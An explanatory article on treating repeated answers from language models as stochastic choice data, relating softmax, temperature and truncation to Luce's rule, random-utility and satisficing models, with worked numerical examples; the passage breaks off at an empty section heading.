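# Repeated sampling of language models as stochastic choice data

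## Choice frequencies and how a language model produces them

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most language models pick each next piece of text partly at random, so a user who sends the same question twice may get two different answers. In repeated sampling, a researcher sends one question many times, usually a choice among a few fixed options, and records the share of answers that go to each option. Economists and psychologists have long studied such shares in human subjects, calling them stochastic choice data, and have developed mathematical models of them. Researchers now fit those models to language models' answers too.

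One reason to sample a language model's choices repeatedly is that firms and households give these models decisions with no single right answer, such as how much risk to take with savings, and want to know the models' tendencies. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated attitudes to risk for twelve models from choices between investment portfolios. Repeated sampling is also useful scientifically because a language model starts every new conversation from the same state, whereas a person asked the same question a thousand times remembers earlier answers and gets bored. It is less clear whether the model's answers mean what a person's would.

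### Choice as a matter of probability

A menu is the set of options available in a single choice, and an option's choice probability is the chance that the chooser takes it from that menu. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, write the probability of choosing option a from menu A as p(a, A). If someone has a one-in-three chance of choosing x from {x, y, z}, then p(x, {x, y, z}) = 1/3. The probabilities for a menu add up to one. An experimenter can't observe a choice probability directly, but can estimate it from a choice frequency, such as an option being chosen in 60 of 100 answers. The estimate gets closer to the probability as the number of answers grows.

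In the textbook account of choice, a person has a fixed ranking of the options and always takes the best one available. But real people offered the same two lotteries on two occasions sometimes change their answer. The frequencies of their answers hold information that a single choice lacks, and writing the changes off as error would discard it. For example, a person who picks tea over coffee 95 times in 100 and a person who picks it 55 times in 100 both lean towards tea, but the first does so much more consistently. Frequencies can also separate accounts of how someone chooses. As Aguiar and colleagues point out, a record with one choice per menu cannot distinguish a person who looks for the best option from a person who stops at the first one that is good enough, but choice probabilities sometimes can.

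The simplest model of choice probabilities goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. Each option a has a fixed positive weight w(a), and the chooser takes options in proportion to their weights:

p(a, A) = w(a) / Σ w(b), where the sum runs over every option b in the menu A.

Suppose tea has weight 3 and coffee has weight 2. On a menu of just these two, tea has probability 3/5 (0.60) and coffee 2/5 (0.40). Adding juice, with weight 1, raises the total weight to 6, so the probabilities become 0.50 for tea, 0.33 for coffee and 0.17 for juice. The odds between tea and coffee are still 3 to 2. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that adding or removing other options doesn't change the odds between any two options. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so weights of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

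In a random-utility model, the chooser draws a complete ranking of the options on each occasion and takes the highest-ranked one available. The rankings come from a probability distribution that is the same for every menu. For example, suppose the ranking is tea, coffee, juice with probability 0.5; coffee, tea, juice with probability 0.3; and juice, coffee, tea with probability 0.2. From the full menu, the chooser picks tea with probability 0.5, coffee with 0.3 and juice with 0.2. If juice is removed, its share goes to coffee, so tea and coffee each have probability 0.5. The odds of tea to coffee therefore change from 5 to 3 to even, whereas under Luce's rule they would stay the same.

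In random satisficing, the chooser has a fixed ranking of the options and a fixed threshold for what is good enough. Only the search order, the order in which the chooser examines the options, varies randomly. The idea of satisficing comes from a 1955 article by Herbert Simon, which proposed that people often search until they find something good enough and then stop. Aguiar and colleagues illustrate it with a traveller in an airport bookshop who wants a book that is funny, well reviewed and long enough for the flight. The traveller looks at the books one at a time and buys the first that is good enough. If none is, the traveller goes back and buys the best of them.

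Their worked example has three options, a, b and c, of which only a and b pass the threshold. The chooser takes whichever of these two comes first in the search. The six possible search orders have unequal probabilities, and a comes before b with a total probability of 3/8, so the chooser takes a with probability 3/8 and b with probability 5/8. Option c comes first in the search with probability 3/8, but the chooser never takes it. If all three options fell below the threshold, the search order would make no difference, and the chooser would always take the best one.

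Aguiar and colleagues leave open where the random order comes from. The chooser may go by author one day and by genre the next, or the shop may keep moving the thrillers to the front without the researcher knowing. The same question arises for language models, because a prompt (the text that a user sends to the model) has to list the options in some order. That listing order is visible, but it need not be the model's search order, if the model has one at all.

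### From scores to words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At every step, the model processes the whole text so far, including the prompt and its own output, and computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Machine-learning researchers call these scores logits. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) warn that the word can mislead readers from economics, where "multinomial logit" names a formula for choice probabilities. Here a logit is only a score, so it can be negative, and the scores need not add up to any fixed total.

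A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the logit of token i and T is a positive number called the temperature, then

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service program with four possible next tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these logits are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their total, 19.13, gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The program then uses a pseudo-random number generator to pick a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

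Softmax is Luce's rule with exp(z/T) as the weight of each token. Buchanan and Foster show that it is also a random-utility model with noise of a particular shape. A language model may still violate Luce's rule when the menu changes, because the rule requires each option's weight to stay fixed, while a model's logits depend on the entire prompt. Adding juice to a prompt that lists tea and coffee may change the weights of tea and coffee, and whether it does must be tested by experiment.

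Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T, which has the same effect as raising each temperature-1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. For example, a model that must answer A or B might give A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.40 at temperature 1, ignoring all other tokens. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. At T = 2 the power is one half, and the square roots, 0.775 and 0.632, rescale to about 0.55 and 0.45. Over many samples, the same model with the same logits will therefore answer A about 69, 60 or 55 percent of the time, depending on which of these temperatures the researcher sets. Temperature changes the size of A's lead, but A remains more likely than B at every temperature.

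As T rises, probability spreads over the whole vocabulary, including thousands of tokens that don't answer the question, and the text eventually becomes incoherent. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches one. The formula is undefined at exactly zero because it divides by T, so software that offers a temperature of zero generally takes the top token, a method called greedy decoding. A model with a 0.60/0.40 split would then answer A every time.

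At temperature zero, a model almost always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but there are exceptions. Commercial services process many users' requests together in batches, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that the make-up of a batch can change the rounding in the arithmetic and so slightly change the logits. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen. At a positive temperature, a researcher who controls the machine can get the same sampled answer again by starting the random number generator from the same seed.

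Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before the draw, a step called truncation. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. For the four customer-service tokens at temperature 1, a top-k setting of 2 keeps the two most probable tokens and raises their probabilities from 0.637 and 0.202 to about 0.76 and 0.24. A top-p setting of 0.8 gives the same result because the two original probabilities add up to 0.839, while a setting of 0.9 also keeps the third token. Truncation leaves the odds among the remaining tokens unchanged, but an option below the cutoff will never appear, however many samples a researcher takes. Temperature, truncation and the draw together make up the decoding procedure.

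### One token or many

The process described so far chooses a single token, and in some experiments that token is the whole answer. Buchanan and Foster offer a model two portfolios, one with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 10 percent, the other with 12 percent and 20 percent. They ask for only A or B and end the prompt with an unfinished sentence that the next token must complete. The softmax probabilities of "A" and "B" are then the choice probabilities, apart from any small probability assigned to other tokens. Anyone can inspect the internal numbers of open-weight models, so for these Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly instead of sampling. The companies behind the leading commercial models hide those numbers, so Buchanan and Foster had to ask those models repeatedly and count the answers.

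Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. They sample this reasoning trace token by token, and the answer depends on it. The probability of answering A is therefore the sum, over all possible traces, of the probability of the trace times the probability of A given that trace.

This changes the effect of temperature. Suppose 60 percent of traces end up favouring A, and the model answers A with probability 0.99 after those traces and 0.01 after the others. A's overall share is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, the same as before. But lowering the temperature to 0.5 only moves the final step from 0.99 to 0.9999. Any substantial change in that share has to come from the hundreds of draws inside the trace, and its direction can't be predicted from the 0.60 alone, so the earlier calculation that gave 0.69 does not apply.

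A researcher also cannot compute the sum exactly, because it has too many terms. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of just 20 tokens. For a model that reasons before answering, counting sampled answers is the only practical way to estimate its choice probabilities, even when its weights are public.

### Counting the answers

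To measure choice frequencies, a researcher writes a prompt that sets out the menu, fixes the model and the decoding settings, sends the prompt many times, and counts how often the model chooses each option. Each request should start a new conversation. In a shared conversation, earlier answers would become part of the model's input, so later answers would no longer be draws from the same distribution.

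*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) follows this pattern in testing whether models can randomize in a simple two-player game. Foster ran three open-weight models on local hardware with truncation switched off, and accessed three commercial models through their providers' interfaces, using temperature 1 wherever the interface accepted a setting. The providers do not disclose all their decoding settings, so the commercial models' choice frequencies reflect both the model and a decoding procedure that the researcher only partly knows.

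Models can also favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list, which is called a position effect. Foster therefore wrote every decision problem in 12 versions, using three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both listing orders. Foster collected 40 valid replies to each version from the open-weight models and 10 from the commercial models, where every reply costs money, giving 480 or 120 replies per decision problem. Near a probability of one half, the 95 percent margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points with 480 replies and 9 with 120. This means 120 replies are too few to reliably distinguish a true probability of 0.60 from the 0.55 that the same scores would give at double the temperature.

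Repeated sampling produces a table of the choice frequencies for each menu, laid out like a table from human subjects. Interpreting it the same way requires two further assumptions, and researchers disagree about both.

One question is whether the randomness is part of how the model itself chooses or comes from a sampling device added afterwards. When a model answers A 60 times in 100, the network computed the scores, the researcher set the temperature to 1, and a random number generator picked each answer. At another temperature, the count might have been 69 or 55.

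A choice frequency from human subjects can come from one person who answers many times or from many people who answer once. A language model creates a similar ambiguity because it has learned from the writing of a vast number of people and can express many personas (characters or sets of dispositions), some by instruction and some by default. If a model chooses A in 60 of 100 samples, the count alone does not show whether the answers come from a single chooser who wavers or from something more like a crowd in which 60 percent always choose A and the rest never do.

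## What Luce, random-utility and random-satisficing models rule out

Choices from a single menu cannot distinguish Luce, random-utility and random-satisficing models. Suppose a language model chooses *a* 50 percent of the time, *b* 30 percent and *c* 20 percent. Luce's rule fits these shares with weights of 5, 3 and 2. A random-utility model fits them if *a* ranks highest 50 percent of the time, *b* 30 percent and *c* 20 percent. Random satisficing fits them if all three options are good enough and the chooser looks at *a* first 50 percent of the time, *b* 30 percent and *c* 20 percent. The models differ in what they allow when the menu changes, so the standard tests compare two or more menus. These tests are simplest to state for exact choice probabilities, but a researcher using observed frequencies must also allow for sampling error.

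### Luce's rule and the two buses

If every option has a positive choice probability, Luce's rule and IIA are the same condition. A researcher can test it by measuring the odds of choosing one option over another, adding a third option, and measuring those odds again.

Buchanan and Foster turn this comparison into an index, 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds when the third option joins the menu. The index is 1 if the odds stay the same and falls towards 0 as the shift grows. If the odds of a over b are 2 to 1 on the small menu and even on the large one, D has magnitude ln 2 and the index is 2/3. For a one-token answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, which makes them 4 to 1 on the small menu, leaves them even on the large one, and lowers the index to 0.4. Temperature changes the size of an IIA violation but cannot create or remove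 one, because raising both odds to the same power keeps equal odds equal and unequal odds unequal.

The best-known objection to Luce's rule concerns a commuter who takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. A blue bus is then added that is identical except for its colour. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so the two buses must have equal weight, and IIA keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even. Each option therefore gets a probability of 1/3, whereas one would expect the car to stay at 1/2 and the buses to split the rest. Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using recordings of music as his example, and Daniel McFadden later recast it with buses.

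Luce's rule can handle exact duplicates, such as two buses that differ only in colour, if they are counted as one option. This doesn't work for options that are merely similar. Two index funds with slightly different fees, for example, are neither the same option nor wholly separate ones. Similarity can therefore explain an IIA failure, without implying irrational choice, whenever the new option closely resembles an old one and draws most of its share from that option.

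Buchanan and Foster's test leaves less room for that explanation. They add a third portfolio with a lower expected return and more risk than either of the original two. A chooser who likes return and dislikes risk has no reason to pick it, so it should take almost no choices from either original portfolio and barely change the odds between them. In the experiments, those odds often changed.

### Random utility: regularity and the Block–Marschak sums

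Random utility can accommodate the buses. The car ranks above both buses in half of the rankings and below both in the other half, and each bus ranks above the other equally often. But under random utility, adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing one that was already there. Any ranking that puts a above both b and c also puts a above b, so a is chosen from {a, b} at least as often as from {a, b, c}. This property is called regularity, written p(a, A) ≥ p(a, B) for every option a in A whenever menu B contains all the options in menu A.

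Regularity makes the test with a bad third option much more informative. Say a and b each have probability 0.50, and a dominated option c is added and takes 0.01. Under regularity, neither a nor b can rise above 0.50, and the two must add up to 0.99, so each must land between 0.49 and 0.50. If a rises to 0.60, the data are inconsistent with every random-utility model, not just Luce's rule. Human subjects sometimes show this pattern in the attraction effect, where adding an inferior version of one product makes people more likely to buy the better version.

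Temperature matters more for regularity than it does for IIA. In an invented example, a language model splits evenly between a and b at temperature 1, and adding c to the menu changes the probabilities to 0.45 for a, 0.28 for b and 0.27 for c. Both a and b lose share, which is consistent with regularity. At temperature 0.5, the same logits still give an even split between a and b, but adding c changes the probabilities to about 0.57, 0.22 and 0.21. The probability of a has risen, which violates regularity. IIA fails at both temperatures because adding c changes the odds between a and b. A verdict on random utility therefore applies to a model at a particular temperature, which researchers should report with the result.

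Regularity is necessary for random utility but not sufficient. The full condition uses sums that H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak introduced in 1960. For an option a and a menu A containing it,

f(a, A) = Σ (−1)^|D∖A| p(a, D), where the sum runs over every menu D that contains all of A, and |D∖A| is the number of options in D that are not in A.

One takes the probability of choosing a from menu A, subtracts its probability on each menu with one extra option, adds back its probability on each menu with two extra options, and so on. In a random-utility model, this sum is the probability of drawing a ranking in which a beats everything else in A and loses to everything outside A, so it can't be negative. Aguiar and colleagues recount that work by Block and Marschak, and by Jean-Claude Falmagne in 1978, also established the converse, that if none of the sums is negative, some random-utility model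 generates the data.

Aguiar and colleagues give an example with four options in which a has these probabilities:

- 0.20 on {a, b}
- 0.19 on {a, b, c}
- 0.19 on {a, b, d}
- 0.17 on {a, b, c, d}

The probability of choosing a falls each time the menu grows, so these numbers satisfy regularity. But no random-utility model can produce them, because f(a, {a, b}) = 0.20 − 0.19 − 0.19 + 0.17 = −0.01 is negative.

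Option c shows the contradiction. Adding c to {a, b} lowers the probability of choosing a by 0.01, so the rankings that put c above a and a above b have a total probability of 0.01. Adding c to {a, b, d} lowers the probability of choosing a by 0.02, so the rankings that put c above a, and a above both b and d, have a total probability of 0.02. This is impossible, because every ranking in the second group is also in the first. Under random utility, a new option can't lower a's probability by more when other options have been added to the menu first.

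Computing all the sums requires choice probabilities from every possible menu. Four options give 15 menus, although the four with a single option need no testing, and ten options give 1,023. Few experiments cover so many, but *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2019) gives a short proof of a test that works with whatever menus the researcher has. The test treats random utility as a fixed mixture of deterministic types, each with one ranking of the options. For any collection of choices, the observed probabilities must add up to no more than the largest total that a single type could reach.

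For example, take the choices "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". No ranking can include all three, so each type makes at most two of them, and under random utility their probabilities sum to at most 2. If each choice has probability 0.7, the sum is 2.1, and random utility fails even though the researcher never offered the full menu {a, b, c}. Stoye notes that a finite number of such inequalities is enough to test random utility on any set of menus, but that finding them all is in general computationally prohibitive.

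Passing the test doesn't show that a chooser has consistent preferences. If the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b are equally likely, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each two times in three. The majority choices form a cycle, even though a random-utility model generated them. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) found that 4 of 26 human subjects made choices that fit random utility but violated even the weakest form of transitivity for choice probabilities. They also describe a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to speak as a firm Republican or a firm socialist. This behaviour fits a random-utility model perfectly, but few people would call it rational.

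### Random satisficing in three versions

Aguiar and colleagues derived the testable implications of random satisficing, assuming that no two options tie in utility. They published the article in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2016, but the theorem numbers below are from the working paper dated August 31, 2015. How much the model rules out depends on what one assumes about the search order.

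Without an assumption about the search order, the random-satisficing model rules out nothing. The satisficer in the earlier example accepts a and b but not c. It chooses a with probability 3/8 and b with probability 5/8, and never chooses c.

A different satisficer would produce the same shares. Suppose c also passes the threshold, so the chooser takes whichever option comes first. If each of the two orders that begin with a has probability 3/16, each of the two that begin with b has probability 5/16, and the orders that begin with c have probability zero, the shares are again 3/8, 5/8 and 0. But here c has a share of zero because it never comes first in the search, not because it fails the threshold.

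A researcher can repeat this construction on every menu, with a new set of search probabilities each time. Aguiar and colleagues use this to prove their Proposition 1, that the general model fits any choice data. Other models of limited attention have the same weakness. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, study choosers who notice only part of a menu and take the best option they notice. They show that two restrictions together make the model testable, though neither rules out anything alone: the distribution of preferences stays the same across menus, and the chance of considering a particular set of options never rises as the menu grows.

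#### Full support

Aguiar and colleagues make satisficing testable by assuming full support, meaning that each option on a menu has some chance of being searched first. An option above the threshold is then chosen with positive probability on every menu that contains it, because the chooser sometimes sees it first and stops there. An option below the threshold has zero probability whenever a good enough option is available. So if the data cover every menu, the options above the threshold are exactly those with positive probability on every menu that contains them.

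The full-support model has two axioms. Under the determinism axiom, if an option has zero probability on at least one menu containing it, its probability on every other such menu must be either zero or one. Only options above the threshold can have a probability strictly between zero and one.

The other axiom is a version of the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), a standard consistency condition in economics. If the chooser sometimes takes a from a menu that includes b, this reveals that a is at least as good as b. If the chooser also never takes b from that menu, this reveals that a is strictly better. SARP forbids a chain of "at least as good as" from a to b when choices from some menu reveal that b is strictly better than a. For example, a chooser who always takes a over b, b over c, and c over a violates SARP.

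Theorem 1 in the working paper states that the full-support model can generate a data set if and only if both axioms hold. Aguiar and colleagues illustrate the determinism axiom with a chooser who always takes a when it is available and otherwise splits evenly between b and c. Full-support satisficing can't explain this. The even split suggests that b is good enough, but then the chooser should sometimes come across b before a and take it. Random utility can explain the same data because the chooser could always rank a first and be equally likely to rank b or c second.

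Choice data can also violate regularity while satisfying both satisficing axioms. The full-support model lets the search probabilities change from menu to menu, so adding c might make the chooser more likely to look at a first, which would raise the probability of choosing a.

Data that satisfy both axioms don't prove that the chooser searched. Aguiar and colleagues point out that the full-support model predicts the same choices as a model in which the chooser examines the whole menu, is indifferent among the best options, and breaks ties at random. A satisficer may prefer a to b when both are above the threshold, but that preference never affects the choice, so choice probabilities can't reveal it.

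#### A fixed distribution of search orders

In many settings it would be odd for the search probabilities to change with the menu. Aguiar and colleagues give the example of a bright pink book cover, which catches the eye before a dark brown one whatever else is on the shelf. Their fixed-distribution model has full support and uses one distribution of search orders over all the options. On a smaller menu, the chooser follows the same order and skips any missing options.

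Every model of this version is also a random-utility model. Each search order corresponds to a ranking that puts the good enough options first, in the order the chooser would find them, followed by the rest from best to worst. For example, if a and b are above the threshold, the search order c-b-a becomes the ranking b-a-c. A chooser who always takes the highest-ranked available option makes the same choices as the satisficer. Because the search orders have fixed probabilities, the rankings do too, as a random-utility model requires.

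By Theorem 3, if the data cover every menu, the fixed-distribution model can generate them if and only if the determinism axiom and SARP hold and no Block–Marschak sum is negative. That is, the data must fit both full-support satisficing and random utility. Without the full-support assumption, satisficing with a fixed distribution is indistinguishable from random utility (Proposition 2), because any ranking can serve as the search order of a chooser who finds every option good enough.

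### Why positive probabilities hide the threshold

The determinism axiom of the satisficing models applies only to options that have zero probability on some menu. Their other axiom, SARP, can be violated only if some preference is strict, which also requires a zero probability. Both axioms therefore hold automatically if every option has a positive probability on every menu. Aguiar and colleagues note that the full-support model then fits any such data, and the fixed-distribution model fits exactly the same data as random utility.

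Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which is always greater than zero. As Buchanan and Foster observe, a language model at any positive temperature therefore gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including tokens that are not on the menu. This also holds for answers that follow a reasoning trace, since without truncation every trace has some chance of occurring. Exact choice probabilities from an untruncated model can therefore never reveal a threshold. On the full-support account, every option must be good enough, even one that the model picks once in a million answers, and the differences between shares must all come from the search order.

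Counting answers does not solve the problem, because an option with a positive probability can still have a count of zero. Suppose that a and b both have a logit of 10 and c has a logit of 0. At temperature 1, c's probability is 1 / (2e¹⁰ + 1), or about 1 in 44,000. In 480 answers, the number Foster collected per decision problem from open-weight models, there is about a 99 percent chance that c never appears. The counts would then look just like those of a satisficer who rejects c, even though they came from Luce's rule with a small weight on c.

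Truncation produces real zeros, but they come from the decoding cutoff and can fall in a pattern that contradicts satisficing. For example, a and b might each have weight 100, c weight 3 and d weight 2, with top-p truncation at 0.9. From {a, b, c}, a and b together cover more than 90 percent of the probability, so the software removes c. From {c, d}, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so both options remain. Option c then has zero probability on one menu and 0.6 on another, which the determinism axiom forbids. A researcher who did not know about the truncation would reject satisficing because of a software setting.

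### Treating tiny probabilities as error

One remedy is to treat very small probabilities as mistakes. Ok and Tserenjigmid use an idea that Peter Fishburn published in 1978. An option counts as chosen from a menu only if its probability is at least some fraction λ of the highest probability on that menu. With shares of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03 and λ = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.06, so only the first two options count as chosen. The researcher can then apply the satisficing axioms to the options that remain.

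There is no obvious value for λ, and whether a chooser passes as a satisficer may depend on it. Take a Luce chooser whose weights for a, b, c and d are 100, 100, 1 and 0.5. With λ = 0.2, c and d drop out whenever a or b is present, but both remain on {c, d} because d's probability is half of c's, and this violates the determinism axiom. With λ = 0.6, d drops out of {c, d} too, and the same chooser passes as a satisficer with a threshold between b and c. Ok and Tserenjigmid avoid choosing a value by checking a chooser's consistency at every λ between 0 and 1.

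Temperature has a similar effect. In a one-token answer, if d is half as probable as c at temperature 1, it is only about 0.06 times as probable at temperature 0.25, so it falls below a cutoff of λ = 0.2 that it passed before. The researcher would find a threshold at the lower temperature and none at the higher one, although the logits are the same.

Discarding small probabilities cannot separate satisficing from Luce's rule, even with an agreed cutoff. A Luce chooser with a few options of similar weight at the top, and a steep drop from each option to the next below them, will always look like a satisficer once the researcher discards the small probabilities. Researchers can still use the cutoff to reject satisficing for choosers whose weights decline more gradually.

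A tremble model also represents errors explicitly. The chooser usually follows some rule but with a small probability picks from the menu at random. For example, a satisficer might accept only a and b, find each of them first equally often, and tremble 4 percent of the time. From {a, b, c, d}, this chooser takes a and b with probability 0.49 each and c and d with probability 0.01 each. From {c, d}, where neither option is good enough, the chooser takes the better one, c, with probability 0.98. Removing a and b from the menu therefore changes the odds of c over d from 1:1 to 49:1. Luce's rule can't produce this change, though random utility can.

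This separates the two models without any information about search order, but only if the errors are uniform and rare, and only with enough samples to measure probabilities of 1 percent accurately. Ok and Tserenjigmid argue that there is no reason to regard frequent trembles as mistakes.

### Controlling the listing order

The other remedy is to collect more information than the choice itself. With human subjects, researchers can sometimes observe the search. Dean (2017) explains in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that a satisficer should choose the last option examined, unless the search has covered the whole menu. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin found that most subjects searched one option at a time and stopped when they reached one that was good enough. A language model that answers in one token leaves no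 record of a search, but the researcher writes the prompt and so controls the order in which the options are listed.

This illustration is invented, but its options and threshold match those in an example by Aguiar and colleagues. A chooser ranks four options a, b, c, d from best to worst, and the threshold lies between b and c. The researcher offers {a, b, c} many times, randomizing the listing order so that each of the six orders appears equally often. The illustration assumes that a satisficing chooser examines the options in the order listed.

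The satisficer takes whichever of a and b appears first in the list. Across all six orders, a and b each get a share of 1/2 and c gets none. A Luce chooser with equal weights on a and b and almost no weight on c has the same pooled shares. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to look at each order separately. The table shows a's share for each order. Its last column adds a third chooser with a simple position effect, who follows Luce's rule but gives the first option in the list nine times its usual weight.

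| Listing order | Satisficing | Luce's rule | Luce's rule with a first-place bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All orders pooled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lists that begin with a or b separate satisficing from plain Luce, but they don't clearly separate it from the position effect, because raising the bonus above nine can move 0.9 and 0.1 arbitrarily close to 1 and 0. The lists that begin with c separate these two better. There the bonus goes to an option with almost no weight, so a and b remain tied, whereas the satisficer rejects c and takes the next option, which is a in one list and b in the other.

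A position effect that declines gradually down the list would be harder to rule out. If each place is worth nine times the next, a chooser who follows Luce's rule takes a from the list c, a, b about 90 percent of the time, much as a satisficer would. To tell the two apart, the researcher can replace option a with a much better one, whose weight is 100 to b's 1. A satisficer given the list c, b, a still takes b, because b is good enough and comes before a. The Luce chooser takes the new a about 92 percent of the time, because its advantage in weight exceeds b's ninefold advantage in position.

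On the menu {c, d}, neither option passes the threshold, so the satisficer looks at both and takes c whichever comes first. A position effect, by contrast, should persist among bad options. If c has twice the weight of d and being listed first multiplies an option's weight by nine, the Luce chooser takes c about 95 percent of the time when it comes first and 18 percent when it comes second. The distinctive sign of a threshold is therefore that listing order decides the choice between good options, however unequal they are, but doesn't affect the choice between bad ones.

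The chooser may instead stop reading partway down the list. In *A model of stochastic choice from lists*, the chooser reads a random number of options from the top and then chooses among them. Someone who reads two options and takes the better one would choose a from c, a, b and b from c, b, a, as the satisficer would. But from b, a, c this reader takes a, the better of the two, while the satisficer stops at b.

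Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026), in *Decisions over Sequences*, develop the general theory for choosers who see options one after another and decide when to stop. They call the opening part of a sequence sufficient if the choice stays the same whatever comes after it. For a satisficer, the opening that ends with the first good enough option is sufficient. A researcher can test this by replacing only the options below the chosen one, even with far better options. If the choice changes, the chooser didn't stop at that option.

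All of this assumes that a language model examines options in listing order, but nothing in the way these models work guarantees it. The whole list is already in the input when the model computes the first token of its answer. If a model effectively searched from the bottom of the list, the satisficing column in the table would change, so that the list c, a, b would give b. If it were equally likely to start from the top or the bottom, a's share would be 0.5 in every row, as under Luce's rule. A clear pattern like the one in the table would be good evidence of satisficing, but its absence would be evidence only against satisficing in listing order.

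### Thresholds that vary

So far the threshold has been fixed and the randomness has come from the search. Kovach and Ülkü (2020), in *Satisficing with a variable threshold*, instead fix the search order and make the threshold random. The chooser takes the first option that meets the threshold and abstains if none does. Suppose the chooser prefers a to b but looks at b first. If the threshold is low enough for b to pass 40 percent of the time, falls between b and a 50 percent of the time, and is above both 10 percent of the time, the chooser takes b with probability 0.4, takes a with probability 0.5, and abstains with probability 0.1. If a came first, the chooser would take a with probability 0.9 and never take b.

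In the order experiment, a model that searched in listing order with a variable threshold would choose b from the list b, a, c only when the threshold was low, so a's share for that list would be well above zero. Kovach and Ülkü also show that their model is a special case of random utility, so it satisfies regularity and the Block–Marschak conditions.

Aguiar and Kimya (2019), in *Adaptive stochastic search*, keep the random search but let the threshold depend on the menu, which allows violations of regularity. Suppose that a and b both meet the threshold on {a, b} and each comes first half the time, so the probability of choosing a is 0.5. If adding c raises the threshold above b but not above a, that probability rises to 1. They show that their model covers the attraction effect and is more general than random utility. If adding a bad option makes a language model more likely to choose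 a, this rules out random utility and satisficing with a fixed distribution of search orders, but the model could still be a satisficer whose threshold rose with the larger menu.

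## Whether sampling randomness is the model's own choice rule: the theoretical arguments

To produce each token of a language model's answer, a network scores the possible tokens and a sampling program draws one. A researcher who fits Luce's rule to the answers has to decide whether the rule describes the network alone or the network and the program together. A firm that lets a model pick investments would want to know whether a 60/40 split in its picks reflects the model's attitude to risk or a software setting.

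### Softmax as utility plus noise

Economists often write a random-utility model as a fixed utility for each option plus a random shock. On each occasion the chooser draws new shocks and takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling a single token by softmax is exactly equivalent to this procedure. The total for token i is

U(i) = z(i) + T × ε(i)

where z(i) is the token's logit, T is the temperature, and each ε(i) is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. In that distribution, the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The proof shows that token i has the highest total exactly as often as softmax would select it:

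1. Token i beats another token j if ε(j) is less than ε(i) + (z(i) − z(j))/T.
2. Hold ε(i) fixed and write t for exp(−ε(i)). Putting the bound from step 1 into the Gumbel formula shows that i beats j with probability exp(−t × r(j)), where r(j) = exp((z(j) − z(i))/T) is the softmax odds of j against i.
3. The shocks are independent, so the probability that i beats every other token is the product of these terms. That product is exp(−t × S), where S is the sum of r(j) over all tokens other than i.
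4. In reality ε(i) varies, so t does too, with density exp(−t) on the positive numbers. Averaging over t means integrating exp(−t) × exp(−t × S) from zero to infinity, which gives 1/(1 + S).
5. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(z(i)/T) turns this into exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), the softmax formula.

For example, suppose A has a logit of 0.405 and B has a logit of 0, which gives A a probability of 0.60 at temperature 1. If the shocks are 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, the totals are 0.605 and 0.9, so B is selected. At temperature 0.5 the same shocks are halved, so the totals are 0.505 and 0.45, and A is selected.

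This construction predates language models. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, credit Holman and Marley, and later McFadden, with using Gumbel shocks to turn Luce's rule into a random-utility model. McFadden's version, the conditional logit, became a standard tool for estimating people's preferences from their choices. Economists using it cannot observe people's utilities directly, but anyone can read the logits of an open-weight model.

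The theorem shows that two procedures give the same probabilities. It doesn't show that a language model contains utilities and shocks, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that the randomness is the model's own. A sampling program can produce the same probabilities from a single random number between 0 and 1, by giving each token a share of that interval equal to its probability and choosing the token whose share contains the number. Any list of positive probabilities can also be written in terms of utilities and shocks, with the logarithm of each probability as the utility and a temperature of 1, even the probabilities of a program that announces rain on 30 percent of days.

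### One prompt at a time

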